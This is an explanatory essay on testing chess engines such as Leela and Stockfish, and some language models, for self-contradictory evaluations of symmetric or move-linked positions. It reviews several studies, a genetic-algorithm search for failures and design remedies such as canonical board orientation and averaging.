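Haque and colleagues tested only one version of each set of symmetric positions. They left the question of whether Leela decides consistently on symmetric endgames for future work. Such a study could use tablebases to separate positions that Leela misplays in every orientation from those it misplays in only some. The share of errors in the first group would measure how much a consistency check misses.

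Fluri and colleagues conclude that a contradiction means an engine's decisions can't be trusted for "absolute correctness". One contradiction is enough to show this, but not that the evaluations are unreliable on average. A very strong engine could still produce one large gap in 4,000 comparisons. The half-gap bound also can't show how much weaker Leela is than a perfect player.

### Eight pieces, one too many for the complete tables

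Complete tablebases can't show which evaluations on the rotated boards were wrong, because they only cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings, and these random boards have eight.

Researchers have since begun to solve the eight-piece endings. Lichess' *Op1* announces a tablebase that covers "a large subset of practical 8-piece positions". Anyone can look up positions on the site's analysis board or download all 63 tebibytes. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a 70-terabyte collection of endings without pawns and endings with a pair of blocked pawns, and gives the expected size of a complete set as more than 700 terabytes. Since 63 tebibytes is about 69 terabytes, the two articles probably describe the same tables.

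If so, the results for boards like those in the experiment may already be available. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a 2026 forum discussion, Koistinen quotes a count of 2,520 separate tables for eight pieces, of which 868 have no pawns. Only 20 tables would cover every random board, because both sides have a king and the same three other pieces, chosen from queens, rooks, bishops and knights with repeats allowed.

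One lookup would give the true result for all eight orientations. Someone with access to the right tables could use the published positions and scores to measure how far each evaluation was from the true result. This would show which evaluations were wrong on the roughly 180 boards with a gap above 0.5, and how often Leela gave consistent but wrong answers on the other boards. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

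### Breeding boards that fool Leela

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find severe failures, because with 1,600 nodes only about one random board in 10,000 had a gap above 0.75. But if each side has a king, queen, rook and knight, there are about 180 trillion ways to place the eight pieces on the board. Even if most of these positions were illegal, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still mean that Leela gets billions of boards badly wrong.

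To find them faster, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, in this case chess boards, and repeatedly builds new ones from the most successful. The steps were as follows:

1. Start with a population of 1,000 boards.
2. Have Leela evaluate each board and the same board rotated by 180 degrees. The gap between the two evaluations is the board's fitness.
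3. Select boards with high fitness.
4. Combine selected boards in pairs by swapping pieces between them, a step called crossover.
5. Change some of the resulting boards at random, a step called mutation.
6. Repeat the process for 20 generations.

The algorithm ran until it had examined 50,000 boards. One population of 1,000 produces only 20,000 boards in 20 generations, so the total must have included several populations.

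The method works only if boards with large gaps tend to have offspring with large gaps, which they plausibly do. For example, Leela might overlook a winning queen move in one orientation but find it in the other. If a knight in a far corner has no part in this, moving it creates a new board with the same weakness, and sometimes the new square makes the win clearer or the oversight worse. Selection keeps those boards, and the next round of changes starts from them.

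This procedure needs no stronger player to judge the results, unlike a search for moves that defeat an engine, because rotating a board by 180 degrees doesn't change its value, however strange the board becomes. Fluri and colleagues contrast this with an earlier search for errors in Go programs, which relied on a human observer or a stronger model to decide whether two boards were equivalent.

The algorithm also needs nothing from Leela except its evaluations. It doesn't use the network's weights or compute how a change to the input would affect the output, so the same method would work on an engine whose inner workings are secret.

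### Fewer small gaps, more large ones

Fluri and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with random search, using 50,000 boards and 1,600 nodes for each.

| Method | Gap > 0.05 | Gap > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 15.0% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.9% | 0.09% |

Random search found about 7,500 boards with a gap above 0.05, and the genetic algorithm found about 4,450. Of these, about 5 from random search had a gap above 0.75 (roughly one in 1,500), compared with about 45 from the genetic algorithm (roughly one in 100).

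This is the source of the paper's statement that adversarial search found up to 9 times as many failures. The exact ratio is uncertain because rounding allows anything from 6 to 16, and with only about five boards in the random group, chance could change it considerably. A second run of the genetic algorithm found gaps above 0.75 on 0.2% of its boards, about 20 times the random rate.

The two runs could easily differ because the boards in a population are related. Once the algorithm finds a severe failure, it produces many variations on it, so a run that finds a good starting point early can collect dozens of them. Forty-five boards with large gaps may represent only a few distinct weaknesses. The percentages also don't show how often Leela fails on ordinary boards, since the algorithm is designed to collect failures.

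The figures at the lowest threshold, 0.05, are harder to explain. The genetic algorithm favours boards with large gaps, which also count at this threshold. Its first generation should exceed 0.05 about as often as other random boards, and later generations should exceed it more often. But the algorithm found little more than half as many gaps above 0.05 as random search did, which suggests that the two methods weren't measuring the same thing.

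### From 40 times to 9 times

The June 2023 version of the paper made a much stronger claim, that the genetic algorithm found up to 40 times as many failures. These were its figures for 1,600 nodes:

| Gap | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| > 0.05 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 2.5 |
| > 0.1 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 4 |
| > 0.25 | 0.08% | 1.2% | 15 |
| > 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 40 |
| > 0.75 | < 0.01% | 0.2% | more than 20 |
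| > 1.0 | 0% | 0% | none |

Here the genetic algorithm found more failures at every threshold up to 0.75, and its advantage grew as the gap increased to 0.5. One would expect this pattern if both methods compared the same boards in the same way. Neither method found a gap above 1.0.

The genetic algorithm's rate at the lowest threshold barely changed between the two versions, from 9.3% to 8.9%, while the random baseline rose about fourfold, from 3.7% to 15.0%. At a threshold of 0.25, the baseline rose about fivefold, from 0.08% to 0.4%. A fourfold rise in the baseline would by itself cut the old ratio of 40 to 10, so it is enough to explain most of the fall to 9.

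The rise is most likely due to a change in which symmetries the random search used. The June baseline may have used only the 180-degree rotation, as the genetic algorithm's fitness does, and the October baseline all seven transformations, as the main board-transformation check does. That check takes the largest of seven gaps, which can raise the failure rate up to sevenfold, so the change could explain the fourfold and fivefold increases.

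Two other comparisons support this explanation. First, the violation rate in the main check at 400 nodes, which used all seven transformations, changed only from 19.1% to 20.2% between the versions. A general change to the engine or the random boards would probably have affected that rate too. Second, the June version's rate falls from 19.1% in the main check at 400 nodes to 3.7% in the random baseline at 1,600. A fivefold drop for four times the search would be much faster than the improvement on recommended moves, where the rate only about halved. If the 3.7% came from one transformation and the 19.1% from seven, much of the drop is unrelated to search.

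The paper doesn't specify which symmetries the baseline used, and the code allows either reading. According to *rl testing experiments*, the program for testing random boards accepts any set of transformations, while the genetic algorithm has a separate program. The repository also includes a file with the exact commands for the Leela experiments, so a reader could check. The choice of symmetries also affects the finding that results on rotated boards improve slowly with more search, because 20.2% at 400 nodes and 15.0% at 1,600 are comparable only if both figures come from all seven transformations.

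If they do, counting failures per board favours random search, because it needs eight searches to test a board and its seven transformed versions, while the genetic algorithm needs two for each board. Random search would have used 400,000 searches and the genetic algorithm 100,000. The next table gives failures per search.

| Method | Gaps > 0.05 per 1,000 searches | Gaps > 0.75 per 100,000 searches |
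|---|---|---|
| Random search, seven transformations | 19 | about 1 |
| Genetic algorithm, half-turn only | 45 | 45 |

On this count, the genetic algorithm was about 2.4 times as efficient at finding small gaps and 36 times as efficient at finding large ones, close to the June version's 2.5 and 40. The October version's lower headline figure may therefore reflect a change in the comparison more than a weaker algorithm.

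Either way, the result shows that the worst gap in a random sample is a poor guide to the worst gap that exists. A tester who examined 50,000 random boards and found no failure of a given kind could conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 50,000 boards have one. That bound doesn't show how easily a deliberate search could find such a board. Fluri and colleagues expect this limitation to matter more as models improve, because failures may become so rare that only a guided search can reveal them. They leave open whether even guided search can find the important ones efficiently.

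The boards the genetic algorithm found are still artificial. It optimises the placement of pieces without checking whether two players could reasonably reach the position, so its results are better evidence about Leela's weaknesses than about the risk of meeting them in play. A search restricted to positions from real games would measure that risk more directly, but the genetic algorithm makes progress by moving pieces freely, which such a search couldn't do.

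## The same checks on Stockfish and on language models

Fluri and colleagues ran all four checks on Stockfish, Leela's main rival, to see whether their method works on an engine of a different design. Leela's small contradictions come partly from how its search averages values, and its failures on rotated boards probably come from what its network learned. Stockfish doesn't average values and uses a much smaller network.

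### How Stockfish reaches an evaluation

Stockfish evaluates a position as if each player will choose the best move available, so a single strong reply can change its evaluation, however many weak replies there are. Its method, alpha-beta search, also skips moves that can't affect the result. Suppose White has two moves. Stockfish examines the first and finds that Black's best reply leaves White with an evaluation of 0.30. The first reply it examines to the second move leaves White with 0.10. The second move is therefore worth at most 0.10, which is already worse than the first, so Stockfish skips Black's other replies to it.

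The search goes one half-move deep, then two, then three, and so on. The depth of the last completed round is a common measure of how thoroughly an engine has searched. The Chessprogramming wiki lists this deepening among Stockfish's features, along with a table that stores earlier results and several methods for choosing which moves to try first. Trying strong moves first saves a lot of work. If Stockfish had started with the weaker move in the example, it would have had to examine all of Black's replies to both moves.

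Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network called NNUE. Sadmine and colleagues describe it as relatively simple and shallow compared with AlphaZero's deep network. It is less accurate than Leela's network but much faster. In version 15.1, which Fluri and colleagues tested, users could switch to the older "classical" evaluation, a formula built from features that human experts had chosen.

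Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but equal changes in centipawns don't correspond to equal changes in the chance of winning. A change from -200 to 200 turns a likely loss into a likely win, while a change from 200 to 600 only makes a likely win more certain. Fluri and colleagues therefore used Stockfish's own formula to convert centipawns into chances of a win, a draw and a loss, then calculated q from those chances as they had for Leela.

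### The four checks at equal strength

Fluri and colleagues matched the engines by playing strength rather than node count, because a node means something different in each engine. They varied Stockfish's node limit until it scored about equally against Leela with 400 nodes, and had each version play at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the neural evaluation and 4.1 million with the classical one.

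The Stockfish tests used the same positions as the Leela experiments, except that the classical evaluation was tested on only half of the 400,000 positions from master games because each search took so long. The table gives the share of positions with a gap above 0.05. Its last column comes from an extra run on smaller samples, in which the classical version had only 81,000 nodes.

| Check | Leela, 400 nodes | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 4.1 million nodes | Classical, 81,000 nodes |
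|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 25.6% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 25.0% |

Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing Leela's rates directly with Stockfish's. Leela gives a q of 1 or -1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish does so whenever it rates a win or loss as likely enough, which stretches its scale. Suppose both engines find a winning attack on one board but only a small advantage on its mirror image. Leela might give 0.90 and 0.50, and Stockfish 1.00 and 0.50, so the same oversight would produce a larger gap for Stockfish.

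Comparing two checks within one engine avoids this problem. Leela failed the recommended-move check about 50 times as often as the mirroring check, while both versions of Stockfish failed the two checks about equally often. A stretched scale would affect both checks, so it can't easily explain this difference. Mirroring is a harder test for Stockfish than for Leela, whose input is almost the same for both boards.

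On the random boards, Stockfish had fewer gaps than Leela overall but a much larger number of severe ones. With the neural evaluation, 0.8% of these boards, or about 1,600, had a gap above 0.75, compared with 0.02% for Leela. Fewer than 20 had a gap above 1.0. Most of the severe gaps were therefore probably between a win and a draw, with Stockfish rating the board a certain win in one orientation and roughly equal in another. Fluri and colleagues attribute the high number of extreme gaps at least partly to the stretched scale, but also take it as evidence that Stockfish's formula for the chance of winning is badly calibrated.

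### More search or a better evaluation

At equal playing strength, Stockfish's classical version gave contradictory evaluations less often than its neural version on three of the four checks, even though its evaluation is cruder. This might be because a formula written by experts preserves the symmetries of chess better than a trained network does, or because the classical version searched about 50 times as many nodes.

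The extra run was meant to separate these explanations. With only 81,000 nodes, the classical version would lose most of its games against the neural one. Its violation rates rose on every check and were about as high as the neural version's or higher. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does. (One passage in their appendix gives the larger budget as 1.4 million nodes instead of 4.1 million, but even that would be 17 times as many.)

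Their reading fits some checks better than others. Replacing Stockfish's classical evaluation with the neural one at 81,000 nodes made little difference to the rate of self-contradictions for mirrored positions and recommended moves. It more than halved the rate for forced moves and cut it from 25.9% to 7.5% for rotated boards, so the quality of the evaluation mattered in those two checks.

Extra search also helped unevenly. Increasing the search from 81,000 to 4.1 million nodes cut the classical version's failures on rotated boards by a factor of seven, but those on mirrored boards by a factor of only 1.6. The share of gaps above 0.5 on mirrored boards fell more sharply, from 1.0% to 0.2%.

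So something other than the evaluation must make Stockfish treat mirrored boards differently. Fluri and colleagues didn't look for the cause, but separate research on Stockfish found one.

### Forty thousand positions at depth 10

Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, approached the problem as software testers. They tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, at a depth of 10 half-moves, with four relations:

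- The equivalent relation reflects a board from left to right, or over a diagonal if there are no pawns. The evaluation should stay the same.
- The mirror relation is the same as Fluri and colleagues' position mirroring.
- The better relation replaces a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, which should never make the evaluation worse for its owner.
- The first relation examines the position after Stockfish's suggested move, which should mostly preserve the advantage.

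The "better" relation isn't quite sound, because a queen can stalemate the opponent in positions where a rook would not. It also produced very few violations.

Méndez and colleagues allowed for small discrepancies with two thresholds, one for the difference in centipawns and one for the relative difference,

|x - y| / (|x| + |y|),

where x and y are the two evaluations, with the sign reversed where the colours have been swapped. A pair counts as a violation only if it exceeds both thresholds. For example, evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 differ by 100 centipawns, but their relative difference is only 0.05, and the player is winning either way. Evaluations of 50 and 150 also differ by 100 centipawns, but here the relative difference is 0.5, and the change is from a slight advantage to a comfortable one. With the commonly used thresholds of 25 centipawns and 0.25, only the second pair is a violation.

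Méndez and colleagues found deviations from all four relations that they considered more than negligible. They also ran their tool on three other engines, Komodo, Houdini and Gull, and concluded that it was useful for finding problems in chess programs.

### The replication

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues doubted that conclusion in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025). They first repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same results. On the mirror relation, differences exceeded thresholds of 10 centipawns and 0.05 in about 31% of pairs, and much looser thresholds of 100 centipawns and 0.5 in about 10%. Stockfish gave identical results each time it ran on a single thread, so the differences weren't random noise.

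They objected to the depth and the positions. Ten half-moves is five moves by each player, which Martin and colleagues say a club player can handle. They interviewed four titled players, two of them grandmasters, and all four said that depth 10 was too shallow for any purpose. The players mentioned using depths from 18 to 30 or more. The original positions included randomly generated boards, some of them illegal, and endgames and checkmate puzzles that need a much deeper search.

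Greater depth alone didn't eliminate the violations. On the original positions, increasing the depth from 10 to 15 or 20 raised the rate of mirror violations by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the thresholds and lowered the rate for left-to-right reflections by only 1.9 points.

Violations became rare only when Martin and colleagues combined deeper search with positions from real games. On the roughly 600 real positions in the original set, searching to depth 20 lowered the mirror rate by an average of 7.7 points. They then collected 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, played by everyone from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, left-to-right reflections produced violations in an average of 3.4% of pairs, and in almost none when the threshold was above 30 centipawns. The other relations gave similar results, and Stockfish 16 was even more consistent.

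Violations could also appear and disappear as the search deepened. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15's evaluations of the original and mirrored boards agreed, by the usual thresholds, at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, it put White ahead by 0.66 pawns on the original board but put the same side, now Black, ahead by 2.17 on the mirrored one. The evaluations disagreed again at depths 22 and 24, then agreed from 25 to 30, the last depth compared.

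To find out whether such disagreements always end, Martin and colleagues had Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. In every position, they saw no more violations beyond some depth. This is good evidence that long searches usually end the disagreements, but 200 positions are too few to rule out rare exceptions. Even with no failures in a sample of this size, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. Leela's rate of mirrored gaps above 0.1 was only 0.07%, so a sample of 200 would probably have contained none.

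### The order of the moves

Méndez and colleagues suspected that the violations they found arose because engines examine moves in different orders on equivalent boards. Martin and colleagues traced Stockfish's search and found this largely correct.

Before searching a position, Stockfish lists the legal moves. Suppose a program does this square by square, from a1 to h8, and White has knights on c3 and f6. It lists the moves of the knight on c3 first. On the mirrored board, the knights are on c6 and f3, so the program starts with the knight on f3, which was on f6 on the original board. The program therefore lists equivalent moves in a different order on the two boards.

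Plain alpha-beta search returns the same value whatever order it searches the moves in; the order affects only the amount of work. Stockfish adds shortcuts that make the value depend on the order too. For example, it searches moves near the end of the list less deeply, on the assumption that the best ones come early. A quiet move that wins a piece in nine half-moves may get a full search if it is third on the list, but a search too shallow to reveal the win if it is twentieth. As the search deepens, Stockfish uses earlier results to put promising moves first, so the original order matters less.

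Martin and colleagues tested this explanation with two modified versions of Stockfish. One sorted the legal moves by their numerical codes. The other, which they used for the transformed boards, first converted each move to its counterpart on the original board, then sorted the same way, so that corresponding moves came in the same order. They counted a difference as explained by move order if it fell to exactly zero.

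The table gives their results for mirrored positions. Differences are in pawns, and the means are much larger than the medians because a forced mate counts as a very large score.

| Positions | Depth | Median difference | Mean difference | Explained by move order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0.10 | 3.23 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 0 | 3.66 | 10.0% |
| Lichess games | 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 64.5% |
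| Lichess games | 20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.9% |

At depth 10, the order in which Stockfish searches moves explains nearly all the differences on random boards and about two-thirds of those in positions from real games. The result also suggests that Stockfish's evaluation function treats mirrored positions alike, because otherwise giving both searches the same order could hardly have brought so many differences to exactly zero. This would explain why Fluri and colleagues found similar mirroring rates with the neural and classical evaluations at the same number of nodes.

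The explanation is much less complete at depth 20, where the same order removed only a tenth of the differences on random boards and a twentieth of those in real games. If differences below 0.4 pawns also count as explained, the share rises to about half for both. That threshold is generous, since one of the players interviewed said that changes of 0.4 to 0.5 start to be critical in some openings.

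The table of stored results may account for some of the rest. Stockfish looks up each entry by a code computed from the position, and a position and its mirror image have different codes. As the table fills, the searches of the two positions may overwrite different results. Martin and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit the larger unexplained share in longer searches.

The largest differences at depth 20 all occurred when Stockfish found a forced mate on one board but not on its mirror image. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of those from Lichess. Using the same move order on both boards reduced the difference to below 0.4 pawns in about 45% of these random positions and 60% of the Lichess ones. Martin and colleagues couldn't explain the others, about 2% of all the random positions and 0.2% of the Lichess ones. A look at some of them suggested that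 one side usually had a very large advantage already, so missing the mate may often not have changed the result.

### A feature or a bug

Martin and colleagues call the discrepancies "a feature, not a bug". When a search begins, Stockfish has no information about which moves are best, so any order of searching them is as good as another. Programmers could make the order the same on equivalent boards, but this would slow the engine down without making it play better. They think the test isn't an effective way to find faults in Stockfish, because it reports thousands of discrepancies that Stockfish's developers have no reason to fix.

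Fluri and colleagues use "bug" for every violation of their strict rules, and nothing in the replication contradicts this usage. If Stockfish puts the same side ahead by 0.66 pawns on one board and by 2.17 on its mirror image, at least one number is inaccurate, even if the difference can be explained and the code works as intended.

The disagreement is about whether an engine should be judged by the evaluation it gives at a fixed search budget. Martin and colleagues treat an evaluation from a shallow search as provisional. They hold that an engine's purpose is to give a good evaluation when the search is complete, so an early one that later improves is not a fault. They call it a "fatal methodological flaw" to test engines without taking depth into account.

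Fluri and colleagues treat whatever the engine returns as its answer, as happens in a game, where the clock forces the engine to stop and choose a move. When Leela recommended the rook move to e8 after 400 nodes, a longer search might have led to a different recommendation, but a player who had followed this one would already have been mated. Many people also use engines on websites at about depth 20, and for them the result at that depth is the final answer rather than a draft.

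Martin and colleagues are right that a violation rate means little unless the search budget is also given. In Fluri and colleagues' results, Leela's violations became much rarer when the search increased from 1 to 3,200 nodes. It is also reasonable to ignore differences of a few centipawns at depth 10, and a list of them would do little to help a developer find programming mistakes.

But the advice to search longer doesn't tell a user when to stop. In Carlsen's position, the two evaluations agreed for eight depths in a row and then differed by a pawn and a half. A user who checked only the original board would have had no warning, but comparing it with the mirrored board at depth 20 would have shown that the evaluation was unreliable. The order of moves has nothing to do with the position itself, so the size of the change it causes is a useful sign of how far to trust the evaluation. A consistency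 check can therefore help users judge an evaluation even when the code has no bugs.

### What carries over to Leela

Stockfish and Leela both contradict themselves less when they search more, and both can give very different evaluations when one search finds a forced mate that the other misses. Martin and colleagues' finding about realistic positions suggests that Leela's failure rate on rotated boards, measured only on random positions, might be lower in real games.

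Their explanation applies much less well to Leela, which doesn't shorten its search of a move because of the move's place in a list. The order in which Leela generates moves should matter only if two of them have exactly the same search score, so sorting the moves would remove few of its contradictions.

The conclusion that the discrepancies are harmless side effects of search is also harder to defend for Leela's rotated boards, because much of the error probably comes from the network itself and extra search reduced it only slowly.

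Martin and colleagues limit their criticism to the relations they tested on Stockfish. They suggest that metamorphic testing may be more useful for other kinds of chess program, including those based on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Language models

*Beyond Accuracy*, which first appeared in December 2025, applied similar tests to six general-purpose language models. Each model received a position as a line of FEN text and had to give an evaluation in centipawns. The positions for the board transformations came from playing random legal moves, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each set contained 500 pairs of positions. Three sets tested symmetries of the board: a 180-degree rotation of boards without pawns, a left-to-right reflection, and a swap of the colours.

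The table gives the average difference, in centipawns, between the two evaluations in the December 2025 version. The last column, from a revised version, gives the share of pairs whose evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns (roughly the value of a knight or bishop) on reflections, colour swaps and a third test that described the same position in two formats.

| Model | Half-turn | Reflection | Colour swap | Differed by more than 300, without half-turns |
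|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 39.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 40.9% |

The first version concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo were robust and that GPT-5.1 was accurate but "brittle", because its average error on rotated boards was by far the largest. The revised version withdrew this contrast. All six models failed on rotated boards. Even the best model's evaluations of the two boards in a pair were within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

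The averages hid most of these failures because they covered only pairs for which a model gave two usable scores. On the rotated boards, the models gave no score in 1,367 of 3,000 attempts, and usually wrongly declared the position illegal. On the same boards before rotation, they gave no score 355 times. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. The prompt suggested a score of about 30,000 for a forced mate, and one wrong answer of that size adds 60 centipawns to an average over 500 pairs.

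The models' explanations suggest that many of these failures began with misreading the board. The models often claimed that one side had two kings, or placed a king on a square where there was none. FEN lists the board from Black's end to White's, so in ordinary games most of Black's pieces come early in the line. A half-turn of the board reverses this. *Beyond Accuracy* proposes that the models rely on the usual pattern of the text and can't reliably reconstruct a board that departs from it. Leela can't make this mistake, because its program places every piece on the correct square before the network evaluates the position.

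The test has some weaknesses. In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the original board had castling rights that the rotated one lacked, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent. The pawnless boards were also artificial, since the researchers made them by removing the pawns from positions reached by random play. This artificiality can't fully explain the refusals, because there were far fewer of them before rotation.

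The text format also doesn't by itself prevent a model from handling unfamiliar boards. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of 270 million parameters on positions in FEN, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. On several kinds of board that never occurred in its training, such as shuffled starting positions, the model chose a legal move at least 96% of the time. On boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose a legal move 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. They didn't compare the model's evaluations of equivalent boards, so those evaluations might still contradict each other.

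The defence that Stockfish's contradictions disappear with more search has no direct equivalent for these language models. Five of the six answered without intermediate reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned first but had one of the two highest rates of inconsistent pairs. On the three symmetry tests, 578 of its 2,376 scores implied a forced mate, although Stockfish's reference search had found no mate in any of those positions. This doesn't show that reasoning makes evaluations less consistent, because the models differ in many other ways. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that a proper test would run the same model with and without reasoning.

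## Building an engine that cannot contradict itself in these ways

Longer searches make Leela's contradictions rarer but don't eliminate them. Developers can also address the causes by giving the network the same input for every equivalent board, averaging its outputs over those boards, or training it to keep its evaluation steady from one move to the next.

### One orientation for every board

A network always gives the same output for the same input, whatever it has learned. If the engine first converts all eight versions of a pawnless board into one standard version, called the canonical form, the network can't contradict itself on them.

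Leela's developers added this option in version 0.25, in 2020. The notes for a test release, quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, give the aim as avoiding "multiple positions that are trivially equivalent with different network inputs". Leela Chess Zero's notes for the final release describe the format as "allowing board flips and rotations". They don't specify how the engine picks an orientation, but the rules of chess limit the choice:

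- If either player can still castle, the board must stay as it is.
- If nobody can castle but there are pawns, the engine may reflect the board from left to right.
- If there are no pawns and no castling rights, it may use all seven rotations and reflections.

The engine can use a simple rule to choose the board's orientation, based on where the king of the player to move stands. It reflects the board from left to right if this king is on the e- to h-files. On a pawnless board, it then reflects from top to bottom if the king is in the upper half, and over the diagonal from a1 to h8 if the king is above that diagonal. A king on h7 goes to a7, then a2, then b1, and a king on g8 goes to b8, then b1. If the king is on the diagonal, two orientations remain, and the engine has to use the position of another piece to choose between them.

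This would remove the network's part in the failures on rotated boards. Mirrored boards need one more change, because their inputs still differ in the grid that marks whose turn it is. Filling that grid with zeros for both colours would fix this without any loss of speed. Neither change would affect the failures on forced or recommended moves, since no reflection turns the position before a move into the position after it.

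The high failure rate on rotated boards suggests that the network Fluri and colleagues tested, T807785, didn't use the canonical format. A discussion of Leela's training code also suggests this. Ttl (2019), in *Randomly flip training positions*, proposed training on reflected boards, and in October 2021 another contributor, Tilps, commented that a move to "input format 4" would make the proposal obsolete but was "still pending". The training run that produced T807785 began about five months later and, according to Leela Chess Zero's list of runs, started from a network trained on the previous run's data. Anyone with the network file could check its input format, because Leela's conversion program prints it. lczerolens' *Convert Official Weights* shows the printout for one Leela network, which has the classic format.

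### Why the search could still differ

Even with canonical inputs, two searches of equivalent boards might diverge. The engine still lists the legal moves on the actual board, so turning the board changes their order, which may decide between two moves with exactly the same score. Slight randomness in the graphics processor can also change the engine's choice between closely scored moves.

A stricter method is to convert the starting position once, run the whole search on the converted board and translate the chosen move back at the end. All eight boards then lead to the same search. This would work with any existing network and add almost no computation.

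It would also make Leela pass the check without making it better at chess. All eight boards would get the standard version's evaluation, even if Leela's evaluation of another version was more accurate.

A similar method would prevent contradictions on forced moves. If a position has only one legal move, the engine can play it before the search begins and reverse the sign of the result. The evaluations before and after the move then come from the same search, provided that the engine has the same record of earlier moves in both cases. This method does not work for recommended moves, because the engine has to search before it knows which move it recommends.

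Canonical inputs can improve an engine if its developers also train the network on them, because the network no longer has to learn the same pattern in several orientations. Leorik, a smaller engine with a network of the type Stockfish uses, is an example. *Devlog of Leorik*, by the engine's author, lithander, reports that reflecting the board whenever the king is on the e- to h-files made the engine 10% slower but gained 20 Elo. Leorik slowed down because it normally updates the network's first layer after each move, but has to recompute that layer when a king crosses the middle of the board. Leela's network computes every position from scratch, so reflecting its input should slow it down very little.

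Leorik's version is only approximately correct. Its network has no input for castling rights, so the engine also reflects boards where a player can still castle. lithander measured playing strength and didn't report how consistent the evaluations were.

### Averaging over all the copies

An engine can also evaluate every equivalent board and take the mean:

average = (f(board) + f(transformed board 1) + … + f(transformed board 7)) / 8

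Rotating the board only changes the order of the eight terms, so the average stays the same. The engine would also have to average the policy, after translating each move back to the original board. AlphaGo Zero used less computation by evaluating each position in one randomly chosen orientation, but this doesn't guarantee consistent evaluations of any single position. AlphaZero dropped that method, but a chess engine could still average where the rules allow, using eight copies of a pawnless board and two copies of a board that has pawns but no castling rights.

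Averaging over all eight copies of a pawnless board takes eight network calls instead of one. A search of 400 nodes would then need 3,200 calls, or the engine could keep to 400 calls and search only 50 nodes. With pawns on the board, the average would use only two copies, so 400 calls would cover 200 nodes. In the June 2023 version of Fluri and colleagues' paper, cutting the search from 400 nodes to 200 alone made failures on recommended moves 1.4 times as common, so averaging could fix contradictions between mirrored boards but add more on recommended moves. The full average may take less than eight times as long, because a graphics processor can evaluate the copies together.

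In return, averaging makes evaluations more accurate as well as more consistent. Let q₁ to q₈ be the evaluations of the eight boards, q̄ their average and v the true value. Then

mean of (qᵢ - v)² = (q̄ - v)² + mean of (qᵢ - q̄)².

The left side is the typical squared error of a single evaluation. The squared error of the average is smaller by the last term, which measures how much the eight evaluations disagree. Suppose the true value is 0, and Leela gives four of the boards 0.20 and the other four 0.40. The typical squared error is 0.10, and the squared error of the average is 0.09. Averaging removes the disagreement, but the average is still wrong by 0.30 because all eight boards share that part of the error.

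### Training on reflected boards

Developers can avoid the extra computation during play by training the network on reflected boards. Ttl tried this with Leela, reflecting positions from left to right when castling was no longer possible. The first network trained this way was 21.5 ± 7.9 Elo weaker than an ordinary one over 1,000 games at 800 nodes.

One problem was that the input included earlier positions. If a player castled a few moves ago, an earlier board can still show the king on e1, which the reflection moves to d1. This sequence doesn't occur in ordinary games. Even without this flaw, reflected boards are unusual because players castle kingside more often than queenside. Ttl trained a separate network to tell which positions were reflected, and it was right 89% of the time on a set in which 41% were reflected.

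Ttl then limited the reflections to positions with fewer than 16 pieces in which neither king had recently stood on a starting or castling square. The new network was stronger than the ordinary one by 7.8 ± 7.9 Elo at 800 nodes and 17.2 ± 7.2 at 1,600. Ttl cautioned that the difference could be random variation. The comparison also used only one trained network of each kind.

These matches measured strength, so they don't show whether the evaluations of reflected boards became more alike. This kind of training encourages symmetry but doesn't enforce it, so a network that can recognise a reflected board can still evaluate it differently from the original.

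### Training for a steady value along the best line

For recommended moves, the most relevant remedy is a training method called path consistency. Zhao, Tu and Xu (2022), in *Efficient Learning for AlphaZero via Path Consistency*, started from the fact that, with best play, the value of a game stays the same from one position to the next, as long as we always state it from the same player's side. They added a penalty to AlphaZero's training for breaking this rule:

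total loss = AlphaZero's loss + λ × (v - v̄)²

AlphaZero's loss pulls the network's value towards the result of the game and its policy towards the moves the search preferred. PCZero adds a penalty term with weight λ. In this term, v is the network's value for a position and v̄ is the average value over a window of positions along the estimated best line. According to PCZero's code repository, that line includes both moves already played and future moves the search examined.

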